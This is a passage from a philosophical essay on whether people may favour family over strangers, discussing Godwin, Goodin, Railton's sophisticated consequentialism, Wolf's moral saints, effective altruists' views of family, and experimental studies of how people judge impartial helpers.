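The clergyman Samuel Parr attacked Godwin's dismissal of family feeling in a sermon in 1800, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* (2000). By then Godwin had married the writer Mary Wollstonecraft, who died in 1797 after giving birth, and he was bringing up her two daughters. He now listed "the unqualified condemnation of the private affections" among his book's three main errors. In later editions he replaced the mother in the fire with a father, but he never changed his mind about whom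 to save. He told Parr that such extraordinary cases were unlikely to disturb ordinary family life. He also came to think that people learn how to benefit others by loving their families, and that this affection can spread beyond the home.

### School fees or mosquito nets

Many parents face a choice between spending money on their own child and using it to save strangers' lives. Suppose Daniel takes home $90,000 a year and has an eleven-year-old daughter, Rosa. She can go to a decent free school nearby or to a private school that charges $11,000 a year. GiveWell estimates that mosquito nets save a life for about $5,500, so a year's fees could save two children, and seven years' fees could save fourteen.

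By GiveWell's moral weights, fourteen young children's lives are worth 14 × 134 = 1,876 units. Suppose, very generously, that the private school would double Rosa's consumption for forty years. She would gain one unit a year, or 40 units. To justify the fees, Daniel would have to give her good about 47 times as much weight as other children's. If the school raised her consumption by only 10 per cent, he would have to give it about 340 times as much.

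So showing that parents may favour their children isn't enough to justify the fees. Such an argument might justify only reading to Rosa at bedtime or saving her first from a fire.

### Impartial reasons to favour one's own

In *When Is Impartiality Morally Appropriate?*, Hooker distinguishes using impartial benevolence to decide what to do from assessing moral rules impartially. Godwin used impartial benevolence to decide what to do, but many later impartialists have argued that the world goes better, judged impartially, when people favour those close to them.

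One argument is that people are best at helping those they know. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick wrote in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that most of us lack the power or the knowledge to do much good to more than a few people, so it is just as well that our strongest affections are limited to a few. Daniel can tell when Rosa is worried about something, and a stranger can't. This is a good reason for him to spend his evenings with her instead of with a child across town, but a poor reason to pay the fees. A London clerk in 1874 could do almost nothing for a child in Nigeria, but Daniel can do a great deal for one without knowing her, because a bed net works just as well whoever pays for it.

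Another argument is that people are better cared for when particular people are responsible for them. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), the philosopher R. M. Hare suggested that if mothers cared equally for all the world's children, their responsibility would be diluted until it vanished, and children would be worse looked after. *What is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (Goodin 1988) develops this idea into a general account of special duties. Goodin imagines hundreds of people on a beach watching a swimmer drown. If they all rush in, they will get in one another's way and several may drown, so the beach needs a lifeguard. Everybody has a duty to rescue the swimmer, but the lifeguard's appointment makes that duty especially hers. Similarly, hospital patients do better with a doctor of their own than with a small share of every doctor's time. Goodin calls such special duties "distributed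 general duties", and he notes that a child's psychological development may depend on having a particular champion.

This account gives Daniel a strong duty to Rosa, but also a duty to other people's children. Goodin holds that anyone whose protector is missing or can't do the job becomes the "residual responsibility" of everyone else. He also thinks that people assigned to protect others should get enough resources to do it. He is writing about states and refugees, but the reasoning seems to apply equally to families. A mother in northern Nigeria who can't afford a net is willing to protect her child but lacks the means, so the child is partly Daniel's responsibility. Goodin concludes that, as the world is now, it is often, and perhaps ordinarily, wrong to put the claims of one's compatriots first.

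Goodin sees that his argument might prove too much. Well-off Swedes know that the welfare state will feed their children if they don't, so the argument might imply that they should send all their own food to starving people in Africa. He answers that nobody has to do everything alone, and that one of our more important duties is to organise politically so that the whole community helps. But a Swede could campaign and also send the food, so the answer doesn't explain why she may keep it. Daniel is in much the same position, since the state will educate Rosa if he doesn't pay.

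Family life also helps people keep doing good. A donor who missed every birthday to earn more money would probably burn out, and a child with loving parents is more likely to become an adult who cares about others. These benefits justify birthdays, holidays and much of the time Daniel gives his family. They would justify the school fees only if sending Rosa to the free school would make him so unhappy that he did less good over his life, which is hard to believe when the free school is decent.

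### The wrong reason

Many critics would object to these arguments even if they justified exactly the right amount of partiality. Suppose professionals in state nurseries could bring up children slightly better than parents do. If Daniel's duty to Rosa is only a way of getting children looked after, the state could reassign it, and he would then owe her no more than he owes any other child. Goodin accepts that whether to reallocate responsibilities is always an open question, but he wants people to settle it in a separate forum and let those who now hold the responsibilities carry them out.

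If Daniel neglected Rosa, she could complain that, as her father, he had let *her* down, but it would be odd for her to complain that he had mismanaged a task society had given him. This objection concerns what makes neglect wrong, so it would stand even if Daniel never thought about impartial principles. Bernard Williams's remark that a man who consults such principles before saving his wife has "one thought too many" is instead about the man's motives.

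Impartialists can reply that the explanation of a duty needn't resemble how the duty feels to the people who have it. They can also doubt the nursery example, because children probably need particular adults who are devoted to them. Both replies are reasonable, but the second applies only to children. Two friends in their eighties may owe each other a great deal, and it is much less clear that old friends must have special duties to each other for everyone to be looked after.

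### Do relationships create duties by themselves?

The natural alternative is that Daniel owes Rosa more than he owes other children simply because of their relationship. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* contrasts obligations to particular people with natural duties, which we owe to all people just because they are people. Seglow (2010) calls special duties grounded in the relationship itself "associative duties."

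Such duties give people agent-relative reasons, which are reasons that refer to the person who has them. Daniel has a reason to help Rosa because she is *his* daughter, and another father has the same kind of reason to help his own. Consequentialism can't accommodate these reasons because it requires everyone to bring about the same best outcome. But they answer Godwin's argument about the two benefactors. If two people have promised to go to different weddings on the same afternoon, both are right to go where they promised, and neither has to think that one wedding is better. In the same way, Daniel can put Rosa first without believing that she is worth more than other children.

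Philosophers disagree about where these reasons come from. Scheffler, who also proposed the prerogative, argued in a 1997 article that part of valuing a relationship for its own sake is treating the other person's needs as special reasons to act. On this view, someone who responds to a friend's troubles exactly as he would to a stranger's doesn't value the friendship. Niko Kolodny puts more weight on shared history. Members of a racist gang also share a history, so he has to explain why some histories create duties and others don't. He answers, roughly, that a history of caring for someone strengthens reasons to care that were already good, while a history of shared hatred has no good reasons to strengthen.

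Simon Keller argues in *Partiality* (2013) that Daniel should help Rosa because of Rosa's own value, and that their relationship explains only why it falls to him to respond to that value in this way. Diane Jeske compares intimacy to promising, in that friends commit themselves to each other, though gradually and usually without saying so. Surprisingly, her view implies that if the hospital had swapped two babies, Daniel would owe Rosa everything a father owes, and would owe the biological daughter he had never met no more than he owes a stranger.

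None of these accounts specifies how much extra weight Rosa should get. Most people think Daniel may save her from drowning before two other children, and many would say the same if there were fourteen. But paying Rosa's school fees won't save her life. Suppose Daniel passes a pond where two children are drowning, and rescuing them would cost him $11,000. Hardly anyone would think he may walk on because he needs the money for Rosa's school. If distance doesn't matter, it is hard to see why he may ignore two children who need nets.

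Daniel faces the choice again every year, and if past sacrifices count, he may at some point say that he has done enough. Even so, someone who firmly believes in special obligations can hold that Daniel owes Rosa food, a home, love and a decent education, but that anything beyond this has to compete with what he owes to strangers.

### When the rich look after the rich

Special obligations also raise a question of fairness. A parent who lives on $360 a year and spends a third of it on her child spends $120. If Daniel does the same, he spends $30,000, or 250 times as much. Both parents are equally devoted and do what morality asks. But if everyone looks after their own, the children who already have the most will keep getting the most, and their parents can justify this as their duty.

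Scheffler calls this the distributive objection. He takes it seriously, although he believes in special responsibilities himself. The objection is strongest against people who think that duties to family come before all others. A duty to Rosa gives Daniel a reason to spend what is his on her, but it doesn't settle how much is his to spend. He may not rob a neighbour to pay for her school. If he owes strangers a tenth of his income, having a daughter doesn't excuse him from paying it, much as it doesn't excuse him from paying his taxes.

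The objection also leaves out how much poor people gain from partiality. Migrants send far more money to relatives in poorer countries than governments give in aid. A Nigerian nurse in London who sends her sister money for school and medicine is favouring her family, and she may be doing more to reduce global inequality than most of her neighbours. Special duties favour the rich mainly because rich people's relatives and friends are usually rich too.

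### What effective altruists say about family

Few effective altruists defend Godwin's verdict in public. Pummer and MacAskill, and even Unger, allow for duties to family. Many members of the movement have children. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, has written that he wouldn't skip an important family event to save time for his work there. Members often say that effective altruism is about how to use money and time that a person doesn't already owe to someone else.

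That is a consistent position, but it doesn't answer Daniel's question, which is whether the $11,000 already belongs to Rosa. If he gives away a tenth of his income, he will save one or two children a year and can still pay the fees. Most members would think he was doing his part.

In *The Life You Can Save*, Peter Singer accepts that parents will love their own children more than other people's, but he denies that this justifies buying them luxuries while other children lack necessities. By that standard, private school looks like a luxury when there is a decent free school nearby. Singer also discusses Zell Kravinsky, an American property investor who gave away nearly all of a fortune of about $45 million and then donated a kidney to a stranger. Kravinsky told an interviewer that he wasn't sure two children should die so that one of his own could live, but Singer doesn't present him as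 a model for parents.

If the strong claim is true, Kravinsky's doubt is fully justified. Anyone who accepts it can favour their children only as far as the impartial arguments allow, and in an emergency like Godwin's fire they may not allow it at all.

### How people judge impartial helpers

Psychologists have tested how people react to someone who puts strangers before family. Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018), in *The costs of being consequentialist*, ran four studies with a total of 2,086 participants. In the first, 192 people recruited online each read one of two stories. In one, an engineer called Janet could spend her weekend cheering up her lonely mother or helping to rebuild houses for flooded families. In the other, a grandmother called Susan had won $2,000 and could either pay for her grandson's car repairs or buy mosquito nets for families at risk of malaria. Some participants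 read that the woman helped her relative, and others that she helped the strangers. All of them then rated her from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Helped the relative | Helped the strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 5.91 | 5.93 |
| Trustworthy | 6.02 | 5.60 |
| Loyal | 6.55 | 4.64 |
| Would make a good friend | 6.10 | 5.05 |
| Would make a good spouse | 6.09 | 4.90 |
| Would make a good boss | 5.33 | 5.33 |
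| Would make a good US president | 4.53 | 5.13 |

Participants thought the two women equally moral, but preferred the partial one as a friend or wife and the impartial one as president. Across all four studies, people preferred partial helpers for close relationships but not as political leaders. The researchers also asked about people who would harm one person to save many, and participants disliked them much more consistently than they disliked impartial helpers.

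Other experiments found a harsher reaction to impartiality. In the first three of four studies in Hughes's *In a moral dilemma, choose the one you love* (2017), participants rated people who acted impartially as less morally good than those who favoured someone close to them, apparently because they inferred that the impartial people had less empathy and compassion. The scenarios included both everyday and life-and-death choices. In the fourth study, participants accepted breaking an obligation to a loved one if there was a strong enough justification.

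McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2020) tried to explain why people admire kindness to strangers yet dislike impartiality. They reasoned that people give more credit for helping a stranger than for helping a relative because nobody owes the stranger anything, but that a helper who has to choose between the two breaks an obligation by picking the stranger. Participants in their experiments judged helpers this way. But when the helper had a role that requires impartiality, participants thought better of someone who passed over a relative.

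In *Biased Benevolence* (2022), Kyle Fiore Law and colleagues ran four studies on helping socially distant people when that does more good, as effective altruists recommend. Participants thought such help was less morally acceptable when it used resources that could have gone to someone closer. They also cooperated less with the person who gave it.

Reactions like these are good evidence about common sense, but they may not tell us whether partiality is right. Common sense is also less uniform than critics of impartiality often assume. In the first study by Everett and colleagues, 81 per cent of participants thought Susan should pay for the car, but only 55 per cent thought Janet should visit her mother. On GiveWell's estimate, Susan's $2,000 would have a better than one-in-three chance of saving a child's life, and some of the 81 per cent might have answered differently if they had thought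 of it that way.

The researchers' explanation also makes the reactions look self-interested, because on that explanation we want friends and spouses who will help *us* even when they could do more good elsewhere. That preference would lead people to admire partiality whether or not it was justified, so an impartialist could fairly discount the evidence. But people may want loyal friends because friends owe each other loyalty, and the experiments don't rule that out.

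The results matter more directly to a consequentialist who is deciding what to do. If friends and colleagues trust her less once she puts strangers first, she has to count the lost trust among the consequences. It may give her a reason to be partial, or at least to keep quiet about being impartial.

### The order of love and the shrimp

In a television interview in January 2025, US Vice President J. D. Vance said it was a Christian idea that people should love their family first, then their neighbours, their community and their fellow citizens, and only then attend to the rest of the world. When the British writer and former minister Rory Stewart criticised this, Vance told people to look up *ordo amoris*, Latin for the order of love, and asked whether anyone really thought that his duties to his own children were the same as his duties to a stranger thousands of miles away.

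Pope Francis responded in a February letter to the American bishops about mass deportations. He wrote that Christian love doesn't spread outwards little by little through widening circles of interest. He said the true order of love is the one in the parable of the Good Samaritan, who stops to help an injured stranger on the road.

Vance's question about the children is a good one, and few people besides Godwin would answer it as the strong claim requires. But Vance's list also puts fellow citizens ahead of foreigners, which needs a separate argument, because Daniel has never met most of his fellow citizens. Even Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian whose account of the order of love Catholics usually cite, held that a person should sometimes help a stranger in extreme need before his own father, if the father's need is less urgent.

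Compatriots don't always come first in law, either. Goodin points out that a state may conscript its own citizens but not foreigners, and may requisition citizens' property in ways it may not requisition foreigners'. It may let a factory's fumes harm people at home but not across the border. So any priority compatriots have is in receiving help, and Goodin thinks that priority depends on whether foreigners have a state that can look after them.

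A memo accusing effective altruists of preferring "shrimp over families" circulated in the White House in September 2026. According to *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026), its author was a political adviser to President Trump who doesn't work in the White House. The adviser also accused the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens", "future hypothetical people over the living" and possible machine minds over Americans. In October, Singer rejected the charge about shrimp, replying that people in the movement had directed $1.4 billion to charities that should save over 340,000 lives.

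Those lives belong to families, so Singer's reply is partly fair. But the memo's author also objected to putting foreigners first, and most of the families live abroad. The phrase about shrimp is misleading in another way. Some effective altruists do pay for work to reduce the suffering of farmed shrimp. If they use money they had set aside for doing good, they take nothing from their own families, but they do pass over other families the money could have helped. Whether that is a mistake depends on how much shrimp can suffer, how many the money reaches and how much an animal's suffering matters, and parents' special obligations don't settle the question.

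The administration's main stated complaint about effective altruism was over AI, not families. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the administration thinks the outlook on AI safety associated with effective altruism could make America fall behind China. Trump called the fear of AI a hoax. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes an effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. The memo's author wrote that the movement had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and singled out Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who says he isn't a member.

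People who agree on whether they may put their family and friends first can still disagree about how dangerous AI is. If there is a real risk that AI will cause a catastrophe, even a father who cares only about his own daughter has reason to worry about it.

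## Does thinking impartially alienate people from those they love?

Suppose that every impartial argument for putting family first succeeds. Children do best with devoted parents, so the strong claim implies that Daniel should devote himself to Rosa. He reads to her, worries about her and does whatever else a good father does. But if he believes that his only obligation is to do the most good, he believes that he ought to do all this because it makes the world better. Learning this might hurt Rosa. Critics say that this way of thinking distances people from those they love, and they call this alienation.

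### The hospital visit and the drowning wife

In *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories*, Stocker (1976) imagines that you are in hospital, recovering from a long illness. You are bored and restless when Smith comes to see you again. He has crossed the whole town to cheer you up, and you thank him so warmly that he protests that he always tries to do his duty, or whatever he thinks is best. You take this for modesty, but the longer you talk, the clearer it becomes that he means it literally. He came because he thought he ought to, perhaps because he knew nobody who needed cheering up more or would be easier to cheer up, and not because you are friends.

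Smith has done you some good, but most people would feel let down. Stocker thinks the visit also has less moral merit than it seemed to.

Bernard Williams made a similar point in the same year in his essay "Persons, Character and Morality". He discussed a man who can save only one of two people in equal danger, one of whom is his wife. Some philosophers had looked for a principle that would allow him to choose her. Williams answered that she might hope he would save her simply because she was his wife. If he also had to think that morality permits people to save their wives in such situations, he would have "one thought too many".

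Both examples also apply to theories other than consequentialism. Smith may be doing what he takes to be his Christian duty, and someone who believes in special obligations could have the husband's extra thought about permission. But most other theories can at least count "she is my wife" as a basic reason. The strong claim can't, because it gives a husband reason to favour his wife over a stranger only when doing so does more good.

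For Stocker, to love someone is to care about that person for her own sake. An egoist can have conversations, dinners and sex with a partner, but he doesn't love her if he does it all for his own pleasure. A utilitarian who is moved only by the total amount of pleasure has the same trouble, since his partner matters to him only as one source of it. Stocker argues that counting love itself as a good, as the philosopher G. E. Moore did, doesn't help much, because such a theory values love but leaves out the person who is loved. If Daniel's aim is that there should be love in the world, any other child who brought about as much of it would do as well as Rosa.

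Anyone who accepts such a theory must therefore either be motivated by its reasons and lose love and friendship, or keep love and friendship and act from motives that the theory doesn't treat as ultimate reasons. Stocker calls the split in the second case "schizophrenia", in the loose sense of a divided mind. He describes the first as "a life deeply deficient in what is valuable".

One could reply that a consequentialist's motives needn't be so abstract. If visiting Joe does the most good, that is partly because it will cheer him up, so she can visit for that reason. She may even be moved more by Joe's needs than by a stranger's, because she knows better what will help him. Baker and Maguire, in *The Alienation Objection to Consequentialism*, find this reply too weak. Suppose she is 90 per cent sure that her visit would help Joe and 91 per cent sure that it would help a stranger just as much.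 By her rule, she should go to the stranger, but Joe could reasonably expect their friendship to outweigh such a small difference.

### John and Juan

Peter Railton's *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984) is the most prominent defence of consequentialism on this point. It begins with John, who seems a model husband. When a friend praises his care for his wife, Anne, John explains that people should help each other when they are especially well placed to do so. He knows Anne better than anyone else does, he is fond of her, and life would be awful if people didn't take special care of those they love. Everything he says is true and kind, but Anne might have hoped that he looked after her partly for her sake.

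Railton agrees that something has gone wrong, but doesn't think it happens only to consequentialists. He also describes Helen, who has supported her friend Lisa through a long depression. When Lisa thanks her, Helen says that Lisa deserved it after all she had done for Helen, and that she expects the same in return one day. Helen thinks about duty and fairness instead of consequences, but she sounds just as cold.

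He then describes a tennis player who is so obsessed with winning that he plays badly. A coach advises him to think less about his results and more about the game. He learns to love playing for its own sake, and he wins more. If he had started losing, he would have given up the new approach. Yet his love of the game is real, and he needn't hide from himself that he still wants to win.

Juan is the moral counterpart of the tennis player. When a friend remarks on how much he does for his wife, Linda, he says, "I love Linda. I even like her." The friend asks about all the needier people he could be helping. Juan replies that the world is better when people can have a marriage like his, and that nobody could have one if everyone kept asking who was most in need. He says that people who try to save the world alone tend to burn out, but also that you can't always put your family first, because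 the world isn't good enough for people to retreat into their own little circle.

John and Juan could agree about every fact and principle. But John thinks about the general good when he explains why he cares for Anne, while Juan thinks about Linda and turns to the general good only when someone asks him to justify his way of life.

Railton explains this by separating two views that people often confuse. Objective consequentialism is only a test of which acts are right, given by the formula *V(a) ≥ V(b)*, and doesn't specify how anyone should make decisions. Subjective consequentialism is a way of making decisions in which you try to work out which act would do the most good whenever you face a choice, and then do it.

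People who follow the second view sometimes do less good, and so fail to meet the first. Someone who stops to compare outcomes in an emergency may act too late. A timid employee may know that he will lose his nerve if he weighs up whether to ask for a raise. John's habit of weighing everything makes his marriage worse, and a good marriage is part of the good he wants to bring about.

A person who wants to do the most good has reason to form habits and attachments that don't involve calculating. Railton calls someone who does this a sophisticated consequentialist. She is committed to leading the life that does the most good, but not to any particular method of making decisions. She usually acts out of love, loyalty or habit, but her commitment means she would try to live differently if she came to think her way of life wasn't morally defensible. Railton calls this a counterfactual condition.

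### The unscheduled trip

Railton tests his view with a hard case. Juan and Linda are a married couple who work in different places and usually see each other every other week. One week she sounds depressed, so he decides to make an extra trip. He could instead stay home and send the fare to Oxfam, which would use it to dig a well in a village hit by drought. Railton stipulates that the donation would do more good, even counting Linda's low spirits, Juan's guilt and any harm to the marriage. Juan knows this and still goes to see her.

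Juan acts wrongly by the consequentialist test, but Railton argues that his character may still be the best one available to him. Suppose that Juan gives away $6,000 a year and also spends $1,000 on two extra trips. If he were less devoted, he would donate that $1,000, but he would also be more cynical and self-centred, and his donations would total only $4,000, which is $2,000 less than he gives now. Each $500 trip still fails the test, because at $5,000 a life, donating the money would have had a one-in-ten chance of saving a child. So a consequentialist should advise him to keep his character, even though it will lead him to act wrongly about twice a year.

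This is less strange than it sounds. Someone who has trained herself to act quickly in emergencies will sometimes act rashly, and the habit is still worth having. But she doesn't know at the time that she is making a mistake, whereas Juan packs his bag knowing that by his own standard he ought to stay at home. He seems to have very much the divided mind that Stocker described.

Railton answers that "wrong" here means only that some other act would have been better, and that people who approve of the trip may be reacting to the kind of man who could write the cheque instead. He adds that whether to blame Juan is a separate question. As with Nadia's cello, his answer makes the verdict easier to accept but weakens the meaning of "wrong".

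The defence also depends on the facts about Juan. If he could care a little less for Linda without becoming cynical, and so give away $7,000 instead of $6,000, then according to the theory he should care less. Railton says only that devotion *may* do more good in the end. It probably does for many people, since lonely people are rarely energetic altruists. But someone with a great fortune to give away, or a rare talent, might do more good by being less devoted.

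### Would anyone want Juan as a friend?

Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, think that Railton corrects Juan's motives but misses the problem, because the character of a relationship also depends on the conditions that govern it. A sales manager may enjoy her monthly lunches with a client and ask after his children because she wants to know, but if she would drop him the day he changed supplier, most people would say that they were friendly but not friends. Juan's love for Linda is also conditional, since it has to fit into a life that does the most good. Badhwar (1991), in *Why it is wrong to be always guided by the best*, had already argued that people can't value each other as ends in a friendship kept on such terms.

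Railton anticipated part of this when he pointed out that a man can be committed to both his wife and his child for their own sakes, although at most one commitment can take priority when they conflict. So a commitment can be real even if something else could override it. Friendships often end when people move away or grow apart, but that doesn't show that they were never friendships.

Cocking and Oakley could answer that it matters what the condition is. If Juan left Linda because she turned cruel, his reason would have to do with her, whereas if he left because strangers needed him more, she could have been a perfect wife and lost him anyway. But a commitment with no outside conditions isn't attractive either. Few people would want a husband who would help them cover up a murder, and Juan's condition comes from the same moral seriousness that Linda may love in him.

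A better reply applies the condition to Juan's general disposition to be loyal rather than to Linda. If he were ready to leave her whenever something more useful turned up, their marriage would lack the trust that makes marriages valuable. Since he wants that value in the world, he has reason to become someone who isn't ready to leave. He would try to change this disposition only if he found that it did more harm than good over his life as a whole, and most people will never have reason to think that.

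That removes much, but not all, of the threat. Juan can't keep his loyalty under review without sometimes thinking about what he gives up for it, and he gives up most of that for Linda. *When Will Your Consequentialist Friend Abandon You for the Greater Good?* addresses when he should drop his habits and go back to calculating, a question it says the debate has largely neglected. If he should never do so, his consequentialism makes no difference to how he treats Linda, but she has reason to worry if he should do so often.

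Ordinary friends' loyalty has limits too. Hardly any bride would complain if a friend missed her wedding to stop an epidemic, and most would think less of him if he came. Juan may therefore differ from an ordinary loyal husband mainly in how much good must be at stake before he puts it ahead of his wife, and for him that could be quite a lot. Conee (2001), in *Friendship and consequentialism*, concludes that all the arguments against consequentialist friendship fail, and that consequentialism encourages its sensible followers to be "tremendously good friends".

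Conee's conclusion seems right about how such people can behave and feel. But the strong claim is also about *why* Juan should be loyal, and the critics have a better case on that point. Baker and Maguire think it very plausible that people should follow some ideals of friendship without those ideals first having to pass a consequentialist test. If so, doing good could still be one basic principle among others, but not the only one.

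### Moral saints

Impartial thinking can also alienate a person from her own life. In "Moral Saints" (1982), Susan Wolf describes someone whose every action is as morally good as possible. A saint who spends all his time feeding the hungry or raising money for Oxfam has no time to read Victorian novels, play the oboe or improve his backhand. None of these is essential to a good life, but a life without any of them seems strangely barren. The saint would also have trouble justifying fine cooking, since no plausible argument could show that making an elaborate duck pâté was the best use of anyone's time. Wolf says she is glad that neither she nor the people she cares about most are saints.

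Wolf considers two kinds of moral saint. The Loving Saint is happy to give everything up because other people's happiness is all he needs. The Rational Saint wants what the rest of us want but sacrifices it out of duty. Wolf finds the first oddly blind to much of what makes life enjoyable, and suspects that something unhealthy, such as self-hatred, drives the second.

A sophisticated consequentialist would let the saint take up the oboe if it kept him cheerful and useful. He could even come to love it, as the tennis player came to love tennis. But his playing would still have to be justified by the good it did, and Wolf doubts that every interest worth having could be justified that way. She concludes that being morally better isn't always the better way to be, because people also judge lives from a nonmoral point of view. She doesn't conclude that morality should ask for less, or that oboe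 playing is a virtue. Someone who agreed with her could accept the strong claim as an account of morality and still deny that Nadia should always do what morality requires.

Wolf's portrait is most convincing for imaginary saints. Harriet Tubman, who kept going back to the area where her family lived, was hardly bland. Someone whose child had been saved by a saint might also care less than Wolf does about whether the saint was good company. Still, the portrait casts doubt on the idea that everybody should *want* to be as good as possible.

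### The bereaved friend

The philosopher Amia Srinivasan applied these arguments to effective altruism in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, a 2015 review of MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* in the London Review of Books. Srinivasan imagines a choice between spending a few hours consoling a bereaved friend and earning some money for an effective charity. Someone committed to doing the most good should go to work, while someone committed only to doing a lot of good may stay if they do enough good elsewhere. Srinivasan thinks even this milder answer misses the reason to stay, which is that "it's your friend that is in distress".

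She also discusses MacAskill's decision not to give to the foundation that funds a hospital in Addis Ababa for women with fistulas, a childbirth injury. He had visited the hospital and hugged some of the patients, but he thought other charities would do more good. He wrote that preferring these women because he happened to have met them would have been arbitrary and unfair to people he could have helped more. Srinivasan replies that people come by their friends and families arbitrarily too, and that what began by chance can come to matter once it is part of a person's life.

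The two examples differ in strength. A friendship of twenty years clearly gives a person reasons to help his friend that don't apply to strangers. It is much less clear that an afternoon's visit does. If it did, patients whom donors happened to visit would have a better claim to treatment than other patients. MacAskill's choice seems defensible to anyone who thinks that charity should be given according to need.

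The example of the grieving friend is a serious problem for the strong claim, for the reasons Stocker gives. MacAskill's definition of effective altruism avoids the problem, since few people count an evening with a grieving friend among the resources they have set aside for doing good. Someone who follows that definition can stay simply because her friend is unhappy, without first checking whether she has done enough good that week.

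John Gray, reviewing Singer in the New York Review of Books, argued that effective altruists are bound to see their own lives as means to the greatest good. For many people, he wrote, a world that valued their attachments only as means to that good would be "hardly worth living in". Gray relied on Williams's argument about integrity, which uses the example of George and the weapons laboratory.

McMahan, in *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism*, complains that critics who raise this objection only repeat Williams's objections to utilitarianism, although Singer's and Unger's arguments for giving don't depend on utilitarianism. McMahan also thinks the objection would excuse too much. If "my being me" and having my own life can release me from saving a stranger, they should also release me from the duty not to kill her, whenever killing her would matter as much to my projects as not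 having to save her.

This argument works against anyone who treats attachment as an exemption from morality. Kagan's example of the rich uncle raised the same problem for Scheffler's prerogative. But an EA Forum commenter on McMahan's essay pointed out that most defenders of partiality aren't asking for an exemption. They think morality itself is partly about what we owe to particular people, and such a morality can forbid killing strangers as firmly as any other. Srinivasan seems to hold a view of this kind, since she also appeals to "your life" to explain why nobody should make money by exploiting workers, even to give it away. McMahan's argument doesn't refute that view. He is more convincing when he says that a conclusion isn't false merely because most people reject it, since most people once rejected the arguments against slavery.

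### Can a true theory tell people not to use it?

If Juan should mostly avoid thinking like a consequentialist, perhaps everybody should. Williams thought it a bad sign for consequentialism that people might have to keep it out of so much of their thinking. Others add that people should be able to recognise a moral theory as true and teach it openly without violating it.

Railton imagines a demon who punishes humanity terribly unless people think like followers of Immanuel Kant, the philosopher of duty. A consequentialist in that world should convert to Kantianism, and perhaps try to make everyone forget that consequentialism ever existed. Railton denies that this would make consequentialism false, since a theory can be true even if people would do better not to believe it. Similarly, a doctor may be right that worrying about sleep keeps people awake, even though her patients will sleep better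 if they forget what she said.

It is odd to say that we have only one obligation and had better not think about it, because an obligation, unlike sleep, is supposed to guide people. Stocker argues that once a person believes her love needs some further justification, she can keep loving only with something like self-deception. Juan is a fairly good answer to this. He hides nothing from himself or from Linda, and when his friend asks him a hard question, he answers it.

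Sebo (2023), in *Esoteric Altruism*, asks whether the same objection is more damaging to effective altruism than to utilitarianism. Utilitarians can accept that the best results might come from burning every book by their founders and persuading everyone to believe in the Ten Commandments, because their theory could still be correct. But effective altruism is a practical project, and a project that nobody should carry out has failed. Its defenders answer the demandingness objection by saying that it is only a project, and Sebo notes that this answer makes the present objection harder to meet.

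Sebo distinguishes three ways the problem could arise. Effective altruists might do the most good by hardly ever thinking about it, which would make their name as misleading as that of a "string theory club" that met to look at planets. They might have to hide their ideas from people who would apply them badly. Or they might have to talk themselves out of their own ideas. Sebo thinks each of these is true to a moderate degree. For instance, someone who sees her family mainly as a means to doing good may not be able to take part in family life in the right way. But he expects that people who commit to a family will naturally come to treat it as an end, whatever they believe in theory, and he considers this tension normal. He also doubts the extreme form of the objection, because it requires impartial calculation to be reliable only for showing that it is unreliable for everything else.

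Effective altruists calculate most openly when giving to strangers, which is also where calculation does least harm. Stocker himself accepts that people can do some morally important things, such as feeding the sick, well from any motive. Smith's reasons spoil his visit because you wanted his friendship, but a child in northern Nigeria who sleeps under a bed net is no worse off if the donor chose it by calculation.

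### How members live with it

Some effective altruists have found the conflict painful. Larissa MacFarquhar's *Strangers Drowning* (2015) profiles Julia Wise, who is married to Jeff Kaufman, the engineer who earned to give. For a time Wise thought she ought not to have children, because the money they would cost could save other people's children. The prospect of never having any made her miserable, and she later became a mother.

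In a 2019 EA Forum essay, *You have more than one goal, and that's fine*, Julia Wise advises newcomers to stop looking for a single justification for everything they do. Her own goals include improving the world, enjoying time with her children and being a good wife, so she spends Sunday morning making pancakes and Monday morning working. If she gives to a friend's fundraiser for a sick uncle, she does it to support the friend, and the money comes out of the same budget as coffee with friends. She keeps a separate budget for giving as effectively as she can.

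This is close to how most people live, and it avoids both of Stocker's options. When Wise makes pancakes, her children are both her reason and her motive. Juan differs because he thinks his marriage must in the end be good for the world. Someone who treats her family as a separate goal that deserves her time in its own right has given up the claim that our only moral obligation is to do the most good.

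The reader who answered McMahan thinks people probably have a duty to give a good part of their money to the kind of charity GiveWell recommends. But he feels unable to call himself an effective altruist, because he also thinks impartial morality is probably false. He couldn't tell whether the movement allows people to care especially about their family for any reason except that it keeps them cheerful enough to give, a reason he found "fudge-y".

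Impartial thinking can also feel alien to people who have never adopted it. In *Getting Good*, a report from an effective altruism conference, Levov (2026) recalls how he first heard about Singer's pond. He was working on a farm, and Zachary Robinson, a prominent member of the movement, gave a talk at a nearby college. Levov hardly took in the rest of the talk because he was busy objecting to the idea of giving money to someone "with whom I have no connection and about whom I know nothing".

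Railton would say that there is alienation on this side too. People who won't let anyone question their lives from a wider point of view may be close to their families and friends, but they cut themselves off from everybody else, and from the sense of purpose that comes from belonging to something larger. Levov tried hard to forget the drowning child, but the thought kept nagging at him.

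## Do we have obligations other than doing good?

A person can believe that she owes strangers a great deal and still deny that doing the most good is her only obligation. Most people think they also have duties to keep promises, tell the truth, repair the harm they cause, and leave other people's bodies and property alone. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the philosopher W. D. Ross listed duties like these alongside beneficence, the duty to improve other people's lives, and argued that no single principle explains them all. Special obligations to family are among the duties other than beneficence, but some of the clearest examples involve strangers.

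### The surgeon and the promise

A surgeon has five patients who will die this week without organ transplants. A healthy man whose organs match all five comes in for a check-up. The surgeon could kill him painlessly, blame his death on heart failure and save the five patients with his organs. Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson made cases like this famous, and nearly everyone thinks the surgeon must not do it.

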